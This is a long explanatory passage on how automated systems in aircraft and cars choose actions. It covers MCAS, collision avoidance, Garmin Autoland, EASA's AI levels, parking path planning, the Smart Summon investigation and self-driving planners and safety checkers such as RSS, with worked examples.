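Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that the left sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim up enough to keep the nose from dropping. The committee criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. It also found that pilots had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training.

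Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that repeated nose-down commands from MCAS had caused the crash. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed about MCAS, but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee had blamed faulty engineering assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

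Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA required MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It also required the system to activate only once for each high reading, and never with more force than the pilot could overcome by pulling on the control column. MCAS still applies a fixed rule, as it did in 2018, and has never had many actions to choose from. It was dangerous because its one action was powerful and it acted on poor evidence, but neither the power of an action nor the quality of the evidence behind it measures autonomy.

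### Avoiding the ground and other aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona.

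The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low flying. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The recovery is always much the same, so the system chooses little besides the timing, but no one has time to approve that choice.

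Collision avoidance between aircraft involves a harder choice because the other aircraft may turn, climb or descend. The ACAS X family of systems handles this by working out its advice in advance. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory explained the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed and the time until they are closest. They assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts and changes of advice. A computer then starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards:

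$$J_\tau(s) = \min_a\left[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J_{\tau-1}(s')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation with $\tau$ seconds to go, $a$ is a possible piece of advice (including none), and $C$ is its immediate cost. $P$ is the probability that the situation one second later will be $s'$, and $J$ is the lowest expected cost from then on. The computer stores the results in a table.

Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.002. These and the other numbers are invented:

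| Time to closest approach | Expected cost of staying silent | Expected cost of advising a climb | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.001 | 0.0003 + 0.002 = 0.0023 | Stay silent |
| 25 seconds | 0.020 | 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.006 | Advise a climb |

At 40 seconds, the other aircraft will probably be harmless, so an alert would most likely be a nuisance. At 25 seconds, it is still converging and the alert is justified. In flight, the system estimates the situation, looks up the penalty for each possible piece of advice and gives the advice with the lowest penalty. If its measurements are uncertain, it averages the penalties over the situations that fit them.

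This method is closer to a chess program than to altitude hold because it compares actions by their consequences. But it makes the comparison before takeoff, so engineers can inspect the chosen action for any situation in the table. On airliners, the pilot normally carries out the resulting instruction. ACAS Xu, a version for large drones, can trigger the manoeuvre by itself.

Pilots must generally follow a collision avoidance system's instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them otherwise. That rule became firmer after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing 71 people. An earlier collision avoidance system had directed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend.

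### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland is more autonomous than any of these systems. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands. Ryan (2026) reports in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* that it chooses the airport based on runway length, distance, terrain, weather and fuel. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026), it was first certified in 2020, on a single-engine turboprop, and is now available on more than 15 models.

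Autoland's first real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told The Air Current that an emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

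Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious when Autoland landed their plane. The software started the landing, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the pilots deliberately left it in control. Early reports suggested that they had passed out. Autoland's automated message reported an incapacitated pilot, and the FAA's statement, which ABC News carried in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), said the pilot had lost contact with controllers.

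The operator gave AIN (2025) several reasons for that decision. The aircraft was in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and nobody knew why the pressure had failed. The pilots also had to accept all of the automation or none of it, so they could not, for example, let it fly the descent but choose the airport themselves. The operator said in a statement quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* that the pilots stayed ready to take over if the automation malfunctioned.

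As of mid-October 2026, this was still the only recorded activation in real-world operation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). The activation is good evidence that the whole sequence works outside a test flight, but weaker evidence about the emergency Garmin built the system for, because two able pilots were watching and could have corrected a mistake.

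The five questions for judging a system show how much Autoland differs from a plain autopilot:

| Question | Autopilot holding an altitude | Emergency autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the objective? | The pilot, who selected the altitude | Garmin's engineers, who built in landing safely |
| Which actions are open? | One correction for each set of readings | Many airports, runways and routes |
| What picks among them? | A formula | Software that weighs each airport and plans a path, with feedback loops to fly it |
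| Who can veto the choice? | The pilot, at any moment | An able pilot, at any moment, but in practice nobody if the pilot is unconscious |
| What happens at the edge? | It disconnects and leaves the pilot flying | It has to keep flying, since there may be nobody to take over |

Autoland chooses where to land, a strategic decision of the kind that the passenger normally makes in a driverless taxi. It does so only in an emergency and within an objective that people set long before the flight. But for those few minutes it has more freedom than any other system in the cockpit, including software that flies the same aircraft for hundreds of hours a year.

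### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot of a large airliner sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with the help of automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently show that this is as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. They drew on surveys, interviews, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments in which one pilot rested for up to two and a half hours.

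The autopilot could usually handle the flying, but the second pilot's other tasks were harder to automate, including noticing when the first pilot is unwell. In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation. The study found no equipment that could match a person across the whole range of symptoms. Fatigue was also a problem. In one experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high levels of it, and some pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

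Waking the other pilot is a slow remedy because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. A sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet leaves a person only about 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask. A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check decisions. In one simulated failure, the lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport and didn't correct the mistake until the resting pilot came back and they worked through the decision together.

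Some of the study's experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to add, so EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs. It wants new equipment for monitoring pilots and reducing their workload to be shown to work in two-pilot flights first. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that a decision on the rules is expected at the end of the decade.

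The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also become stricter about some smaller jets. In September 2026 it stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. That comparison does not show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups had only one pilot, and the FAA had also found falsified records and improper training checks.

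EASA has a separate scale for artificial intelligence in aviation, based on how people and the system share decisions. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information or decisions | Decides and acts |
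| 2 | May decide and act automatically | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Monitors from a distance or is absent |

EASA noted in its 2024 guidance that the person remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, while Level 3 requires new thinking about who is responsible. The scale is for AI, and EASA did not aim the guidance at rule-based software it had already certified, so a conventional autopilot has no level. A learned system that did Autoland's job would be at Level 3 if the pilot were unconscious. The same software would look more like Level 2 with two alert pilots ready to take over, as in the King Air.

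In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time (EASA, 2026). Binding rules will take longer. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and a second will adapt those standards to particular areas of aviation. The 2024 guidance also excluded learned components from the two most safety-critical categories of equipment until EASA had more experience with them. Those categories cover functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft or kill people on board, such as flying the aircraft while nobody in the cockpit is awake.

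## How parking assistants choose a path

Unlike an autopilot, a parking assistant can stop at almost any moment and leave the vehicle somewhere reasonably safe. Its low speed also gives the software time to measure, calculate and measure again. Heimberger, Horgan and colleagues (2021) describe a commercial system from the supplier Valeo in *Computer Vision in Automated Parking Systems*. They consider parking a good place to start with automated driving because low speeds make severe crashes unlikely and the scenes vary less than on open roads.

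### Measuring the gap

The first commercial systems used ultrasonic sensors or radar. An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound too high to hear and times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds has come from an object about 1.7 metres away. As the car drives along a row of parked cars, the measured distance to the side rises sharply where one parked car ends and drops where the next begins. Wheel sensors measure the length of the gap by recording how far the car travels between these two points.

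Ultrasonic sensing is weakest at the edges of the gap, which matter most. According to *FisheyeMultiNet* (2019), ultrasonic sensors often miss or misplace the corners of other vehicles, so the car may have to measure again or make extra manoeuvres. The sensors also can't determine the angle of a slanted bay from outside it. Cameras help with both problems and can detect the painted lines that divide one long gap into several spaces. The test car in *Trained Trajectory based Automated Parking System using Visual SLAM* (2020) has 12 ultrasonic sensors and four wide-angle cameras that together cover all directions around it.

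A parking assistant cannot tell from the length of a gap whether parking is allowed there. A gap across a driveway can be the right size, and the driver usually has to notice the driveway.

### Testing whether the car fits

Blackburn (2009), in *The Geometry of Perfect Parking*, worked out how long a gap has to be for parallel parking without shuffling. The car reverses in at full lock until it is parallel to the kerb, then drives straight forward to the middle of the space. The gap must exceed the car's length by at least

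$$\sqrt{(r^2-\ell^2)+(\ell+k)^2-\left(\sqrt{r^2-\ell^2}-w\right)^2}-\ell-k$$

Here $r$ is the car's kerb-to-kerb turning radius, $\ell$ is its wheelbase, $k$ is its front overhang, measured from the middle of the front wheel, and $w$ is the width of the car parked in front.

Take a turning radius of 5.4 metres, a wheelbase of 2.6, a front overhang of 0.9 and a neighbouring car 1.8 metres wide. The calculation uses Pythagoras's theorem three times:

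1. The car turns about a point in line with its rear axle. The rear wheel nearest the kerb is $\sqrt{5.4^2-2.6^2}$ = 4.733 metres from that point.
2. The front corner nearest the kerb is 3.5 metres ahead of the rear axle, so it swings round a circle of radius $\sqrt{4.733^2+3.5^2}$ = 5.886 metres.
3. That corner must just miss the outer rear corner of the car in front, which is 4.733 − 1.8 = 2.933 metres to the side of the turning point. The corner of the parked car must therefore be at least $\sqrt{5.886^2-2.933^2}$ = 5.10 metres ahead of the rear axle's final position.
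4. The parking car already takes up 3.5 of those metres, which leaves 1.60.

A car 4.3 metres long would therefore need a gap of about 5.9 metres. Blackburn's example has a longer front overhang of 1.3 metres and a neighbouring car 1.7 metres wide. The extra length needed there is smaller, at 1.43 metres, partly because the car's length already includes the longer overhang.

The formula assumes a wide road, a straight kerb low enough for the car's body to pass over, and neatly parked neighbouring cars. It also includes no margin for error. If the sensors measure a gap of 6.0 metres but could be wrong by 10 centimetres at each end, the true gap could be as short as 5.8 metres, so a cautious system would reject the space.

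The car may still be able to get into a gap that the assistant rejects. Blackburn points out that, in the same model, a car can enter any gap longer than itself if the driver shuffles back and forth enough times. Whether the car fits therefore depends on how many movements the engineers allow.

*Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) shows how much this limit can matter when a car turns into a bay from an aisle. In one example, the car can park with 50 centimetres of clearance either forwards or backwards if it can change direction enough times. With only one change of direction, it can keep at least 44 centimetres when backing in, but less than 18 when going in nose first. If the required clearance is 25 centimetres and the car starts by moving forward, it needs one change of direction to back in and two to go in nose first. These results depend on the starting position,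 so they don't prove that backing in is always easier.

### Computing and following the path

The software next needs a path that the car can drive. In *Optimal Paths for a Car That Goes Both Forwards and Backwards*, Reeds and Shepp (1990) solved this problem for open ground. They proved that there is always a shortest path with at most five pieces, each a straight line or an arc of the car's tightest turning circle, and at most two changes of direction. For any start and target there are at most 68 candidate paths, so a program can calculate the length of each and take the shortest.

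For example, suppose a car with a tightest turning radius of 4 metres has to end up where it started, facing the other way. The shortest path is a three-point turn, in which the car drives forward to the left, backs up to the right and drives forward to the left again, covering a sixth of a circle each time. This path is $4\pi$, or about 12.6, metres long. Without reverse gear, the shortest path would be about 29.3 metres.

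These paths, known as Reeds-Shepp curves, ignore obstacles. When obstacles are irregular, planners often use a search called Hybrid A\*. Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues, in *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the version in Junior, Stanford University's entry in a 2007 contest for robot cars. It works roughly like this:

1. The program divides the area into cells by position and heading. Junior's were half a metre wide and covered 5 degrees of heading.
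2. It simulates short movements from the car's position, forwards and in reverse, with different steering angles.
3. It continues from the position with the lowest $g+h$, where $g$ is the cost of getting there and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining cost.
4. Now and then it tries a Reeds-Shepp curve to the target, and keeps it if it hits nothing.
5. Once it has a complete path, it smooths out unnecessary swerves.

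A good estimate of the distance left to the goal reduces the number of positions the search has to examine. Junior's program made two estimates, one ignoring obstacles and the other ignoring the car's steering limits, and used the larger. In a test with dead ends, adding the second estimate reduced the number of positions examined from 68,730 to 10,588. The search did not guarantee the best path, but planning typically took 50 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough to start again whenever the sensors detected something new.

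Planners usually score a path on more than distance. Junior's program also penalised reversing and changing direction, and engineers chose the size of the penalties. *NeuralParker* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a planner that learned by trial and error. Its training subtracted 10 points per metre driven and 100 for most changes of direction, plus another 20 for each change if the car parked successfully. In a successful attempt, most changes of direction therefore lost about as many points as 12 metres of driving. Someone who wanted fewer changes of direction could raise the penalty and get a different path into the same space.

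NeuralParker's network chooses the curvature and length of each arc, but ordinary code checks the arcs for collisions and tests 81 candidate curves for the final stretch. *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model proposes a few intermediate positions and an optimiser computes the path between them. In both planners, learned software has some choice of path, but the car's dimensions and turning circle limit which paths will work.

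A feedback controller then steers the car along the path, much as an autopilot follows a route. If an obstacle appears, the simplest response is to stop until it has gone. Some planners find a way round it instead. *Graph-based Path Planning with Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Parking* (2025) extends Hybrid A\* to use predictions of where moving obstacles will be.

The assistant compares alternative paths, so it makes autonomous decisions under the working definition, but those decisions are almost entirely geometric. Someone else has usually chosen the space, and an engineer could check on a scale drawing whether a path reaches it without touching anything. Which acceptable path the software picks rarely matters to the driver.

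### Who watches and who can stop the car

Much the same geometry can serve four arrangements that give people very different jobs:

| Arrangement | SAE level | Who watches | Who can stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 1 | The driver | The driver, who works the pedals |
| Full control, driver inside | 2 | The driver | The driver, by braking, or the software |
| Remote parking from a phone or key fob | 2 | The driver, standing outside | The driver, through the device, or the software |
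| Automated valet parking | 4 | Sensors in the car or the building | The system |

A parking assistant with full control of the car makes nearly the same decisions as one that only steers, but it changes the driver's task. Instead of braking as usual, the driver has to watch the software work the pedals, notice any problem and step in.

Remote parking makes this harder because the driver can't see every side of the car. United Nations rules limit the distance between the driver's device and the car to 6 metres, a limit that came from the need for a clear line of sight, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*. In 2026 carmakers and suppliers proposed raising it to 15 metres, arguing that longer-range systems had been in use for years without known safety problems. They also said they have to allow a margin for imprecise radio distance measurements, which reduces the usable range to less than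 6 metres. At a meeting in May, Canada's expert asked for more data and Norway's raised the issue of obstacles. The working party agreed to review a revised proposal.

The driver normally has to keep operating the device, which shows that they are paying attention. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) would let the driver show this by moving continuously instead, for example by walking alongside the car. Britain's expert asked how the driver would know how to stop it. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) addresses this by requiring such systems to recognise a simple, obvious action that switches them off.

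### The Smart Summon investigation

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon drives a car a short distance across a car park or private property while its user supervises through a phone app. Tesla classes it as Level 2. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the feature on 6 January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. Its opening notice, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), described crashes in which the user didn't have enough time to react because of the car's proximity or the line of sight.

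NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries or deaths. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. In almost all the incidents, the system or the user failed to detect or respond to the surroundings, typically early in the session. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they couldn't always tell that it was about to hit something.

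In two crashes, snow had partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software didn't detect the blockage. The app's video showed it, but neither user stopped the car. In another case, the car didn't stop for a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user didn't intervene. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation to improve detection of gates and blocked cameras.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. It said that a fraction of 1 per cent of millions of sessions had led to an incident. With two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600, though owners may not have reported them all. NHTSA also said that closing the case did not mean there was no safety defect. The investigation suggests that the feature rarely causes serious harm at these speeds. It gives less reason to rely on the phone user as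 a backup, since a person may miss the same obstacle as the software.

### The garage at Stuttgart airport

Automated valet parking does not need a driver to supervise the car. In November 2022 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a Level 4 system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for the P6 garage at Stuttgart airport. Bosch's *World first* describes how it works. The driver books a space, leaves the car in a drop-off area and starts the process in an app. The system checks that the route is clear, and the app confirms that the garage's equipment has taken control of the car. The driver can then leave the garage and later summon the car to a pick-up area.

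Sensors in the building monitor the driving corridor and provide the information that guides the car. The car converts this information into steering, braking and acceleration. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops until the route is clear. The building uses cameras to detect lanes and obstacles, according to Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking*. The service later expanded to seven Mercedes models, according to Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz readies seven models for highly automated and driverless parking*.

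Calling the car autonomous on its own would therefore be misleading. The building provides the guidance and relies on the car to carry it out, so the Level 4 rating makes sense for the two together, inside that garage. SAE's complaint that "autonomous" can hide a vehicle's dependence on outside communication applies here, even though no person is sending the instructions. Anyone judging the system has to examine the garage as well as the car, because a fault in the building's equipment could affect every car it is guiding.

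### Answering the five questions

People set a parking assistant's objective in two stages. The driver or a booking system chooses the space, and engineers define what counts as a good way into it. In NeuralParker's tests, for instance, the car had to finish within 10 centimetres and 10 degrees of its target.

While it runs, a parking assistant can choose from many paths. It picks one using a formula, a search or a learned function, then uses feedback to keep the car on it. In a steering-only system, the driver controls the speed.

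The arrangements differ most in a person's power to veto a manoeuvre. Someone inside the car or holding the phone can stop it, but may not react in time. A car reversing at 3 kilometres per hour travels about 80 centimetres during a one-second delay, so it would hit a bollard 50 centimetres behind it. In the Stuttgart garage, a driver who has left cannot watch for a bad manoeuvre, so the system has to detect the danger itself.

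When a parking assistant reaches the limits of what it can handle, it can usually stop and leave the rest to the driver. The valet system also stops and waits for the route to clear, but waiting doesn't help much if a broken-down car is in the way. A system must also detect a problem before it can stop in response, and the snow-covered Teslas kept going because they didn't detect one.

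## How self-driving cars choose a manoeuvre

Unlike a parking assistant, a self-driving car shares the road with many people who are moving and reacting to it. Its software has to predict what they will do, and often has to act before it can be sure.

### From sensor readings to predictions

The traditional design divides the work among modules, each of which passes its results to the next. An example is the earlier case of the driverless taxi and the double-parked van, now with a cyclist approaching from the other direction.

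The perception module turns camera, radar and lidar readings into a list of objects. Each object has a type, a position, a size and a probability that the type is right, perhaps 98 per cent for a van and 90 per cent for a cyclist. Engineers nearly always use a learned function for this step, because nobody has managed to write rules that recognise a van from every angle.

The tracking module matches each new list to the previous one. It predicts where the cyclist should be by now, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

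$$\hat{x} = x_p + K\,(z - x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured one, and $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the measurement gets. If the software predicts that the cyclist is 59.5 metres away, measures 59.9 and uses a $K$ of 0.25, its new estimate is 59.6. Repeating this smooths out measurement errors and gives the cyclist's speed. Tracking also lets the software keep an object on its list for a while after a passing lorry hides it.

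The prediction module then works out several possible futures for each road user. It might give the cyclist an 85 per cent chance of riding straight on, 10 per cent of slowing down and 5 per cent of turning into a driveway. These forecasts cover only a few seconds. In a public dataset Waymo released in 2021, a program gets about one second of a scene and has to predict the next eight.

Prediction is harder because other people's behaviour depends on what the taxi does. An oncoming driver may slow down once the taxi starts to pull out. If the software assumes that nobody will react to the taxi, it may wait forever for a safe gap. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem, for robots moving through crowds.

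### From behaviour to steering

A behaviour planner uses the predictions to choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or passing the van. A trajectory planner then works out exactly where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds. One well-known method comes from Moritz Werling and colleagues (2010). Their program generates many candidate trajectories, discards those that would hit something or that the car could not drive, and takes the cheapest of the rest. For the sideways part of the movement, the cost is

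$$C = k_j J + k_t T + k_d d^2$$

where $J$ adds up the squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness), $T$ is the time the movement takes, and $d$ is how far the car ends up from its intended line. Engineers choose the three weights.

Suppose the taxi has to move 3 metres to the side, all candidates end exactly on the intended line, and $k_j$ and $k_t$ are both 1. For the smoothest possible movement, $J$ is $720 \times 3^2 / T^5$.

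| Time to move over | Jerk cost | Time cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 6.3 | 4 | 10.3 |
| 6 seconds | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 8 seconds | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |

The car chooses the 6-second movement. If the van were so close that both slower movements would clip its corner, the car would have to use the 4-second one, and the passenger would feel the quicker movement.

Finally, a feedback controller steers the car along the trajectory, as in a parking assistant. The whole chain repeats several times a second, so the taxi normally follows only the first part of each plan before replacing it.

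Engineers can inspect each module's output to help locate mistakes, but each module also discards information. If the perception module outputs only "van, stationary", the planner cannot take into account that the driver has just climbed back in.

### State machines in the Urban Challenge

In November 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for robot cars, at a closed air base in Victorville, California. The cars had to cover about 60 miles in six hours, obeying traffic law among other robots and human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior, which used Hybrid A\* to search for parking paths, came second.

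Junior's behaviour planner was a state machine, a list of situations with rules for moving from one to another. Michael Montemerlo and colleagues described its 13 states in 2008. Junior spent most of its time in a state for ordinary forward driving. Other states covered waiting at a stop sign, crossing a junction and making a U-turn. In the state for a partly blocked road, Junior stopped, waited for oncoming traffic to clear, and crossed the centre line to get past. Engineers had therefore written a rule for passing a double-parked van almost two decades before Waymo's taxis became known for doing so.

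Under the working definition, these choices of behaviour were barely autonomous, for the same reason as an autopilot's mode changes, although Junior's trajectory planner had real alternatives to compare. A state machine also becomes hard to extend, because a new situation may need a new state and new rules connecting it to the existing states. The rules for a blocked lane, a police officer and a cyclist might each be sensible but fail when all three are present.

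The race also produced one of the first collisions between full-sized robot cars, when MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet hit each other at low speed. The two teams investigated it together (Fletcher and colleagues, 2008). They found that sensor problems had made slow-moving vehicles hard to detect, and that the software had failed to anticipate what the other car would do. They also blamed motion planning that gave too much weight to lane constraints and too little to how close other vehicles were. Waymo's cars also had a fault involving wrong priorities in 2026.

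### Learning to drive end to end

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with one learned function that goes from sensor readings to a trajectory or to steering and speed commands. The simplest way to train one is imitation. If $o_t$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what a human driver did, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that make

$$\sum_t \left\| \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \right\|^2$$

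as small as possible, where $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the network's own choice. The idea is old. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a van with a small network in the late 1980s, and Nvidia showed in 2016 that a larger network could learn to steer from a single front camera with about 70 hours of driving data.

A network trained only to imitate human drivers can drift slightly off the usual line and enter a situation that its examples hardly cover, because good drivers rarely get there. It then makes a bigger mistake and drifts further. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo ran into this well-known problem in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). A separate perception system gave their network a simple overhead view of the scene, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, they found that copying 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, was not enough. They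 had to add artificial examples in which the car had strayed, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

Tesla has publicly gone furthest in replacing handwritten code with a neural network. In early 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with a network trained on millions of video clips. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads the company's AI work, explained the reasoning in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle on a two-lane road. The car can drive through the water or go around it in the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is normally a bad idea, but it is fine if the road ahead is visibly empty. Elluswamy argued that such trade-offs are very hard to write as code, and that a network can learn them from how people drive.

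That is a good argument against writing a rule for every situation on the road, but a weaker reason to trust the trained network. The network may have learned something slightly different from what the drivers were doing, and nobody can find the mistake by reading the network.

### Hybrids and checks on a learned plan

Companies now mostly combine learned driving with a separate check that can reject its plans. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes Waymo's approach. One part of Waymo's large learned model quickly combines the camera, lidar and radar readings. A slower part, trained using Google's Gemini model, helps interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. Waymo trains the parts together, as in an end-to-end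 system, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard validation layer can then check a trajectory before the car drives it.

Nvidia, whose software Mercedes-Benz uses for MB.Drive Assist Pro, announced a sharper division between learned and conventional software in January 2026. A learned end-to-end system does most of the driving while a conventional system runs alongside it, and a third program judges whether the learned system can be trusted in the current situation. Walford reports that the planned version 2.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving system, will also combine models trained on driving data with deterministic, rule-based safety systems. Tesla has published much less about any separate check on its neural network.

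A typical checker tests whether the proposed trajectory would hit a tracked object, leave the road, or need more grip than the tyres have. If so, it tries another trajectory or brakes. Checking a trajectory is much easier than driving, so the code can be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

A program that checks planned paths depends on what the car has perceived. If the car has not recognised a row of cones as a lane closure, a path between two cones may pass every test. A strict checker can also rule out reasonable manoeuvres. One that forbade crossing a double line would be easy to verify, but it would leave a taxi stuck behind a stopped van.

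### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. It turns principles such as "do not hit the car in front" and "right of way is given, not taken" into formulas. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though it could still be in one caused by someone else. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

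The formula for following another car gives the minimum safe distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least it will brake afterwards.
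- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and $a_{\text{acc}}$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. All these figures are invented.

1. During its response time the rear car travels 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and speeds up to 26 metres per second.
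2. It then needs $26^2/8$ = 84.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in $25^2/16$ = 39.1 metres.
4. The safe distance is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

If the gap is shorter than that, RSS requires the rear car to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again.

If the rear car is assumed to brake as hard as the front one, at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 58 metres to about 16. The mathematics is equally sound in both cases, but other drivers are more likely to cut into a 58-metre gap, and a 16-metre gap leaves almost no margin if the brakes are worn. People have to choose the values. An engineering standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption that such a model needs but does not set their values.

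Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out in 2019 that the physical values can also change while the car is stopping, for instance when a dry road turns icy. Allowing for the worst case everywhere would make the car so cautious that it could hardly drive in traffic. RSS can rule out following too closely, but it doesn't cover most of what makes a manoeuvre sensible, such as whether a lane is closed or a van is worth passing.

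### Scoring the options behind the van

A self-driving car usually chooses between acceptable options by comparing their weighted scores. Suppose the taxi's behaviour planner scores three options from 0 to 10 for risk, delay and rule-breaking. It multiplies risk by 5, delay by 1 and rule-breaking by 2, adds the results, and takes the option with the lowest total. These numbers are invented, and a real system would use many more factors.

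| Option | Risk | Delay | Rule-breaking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 |
| Cross the centre line | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 + 1 + 12 = 23 |
| Request remote help | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 |

With these weights the taxi waits, although waiting also breaks a rule because the taxi is obstructing the lane. Requesting help scores between waiting and crossing the line, because the answer may be to cross.

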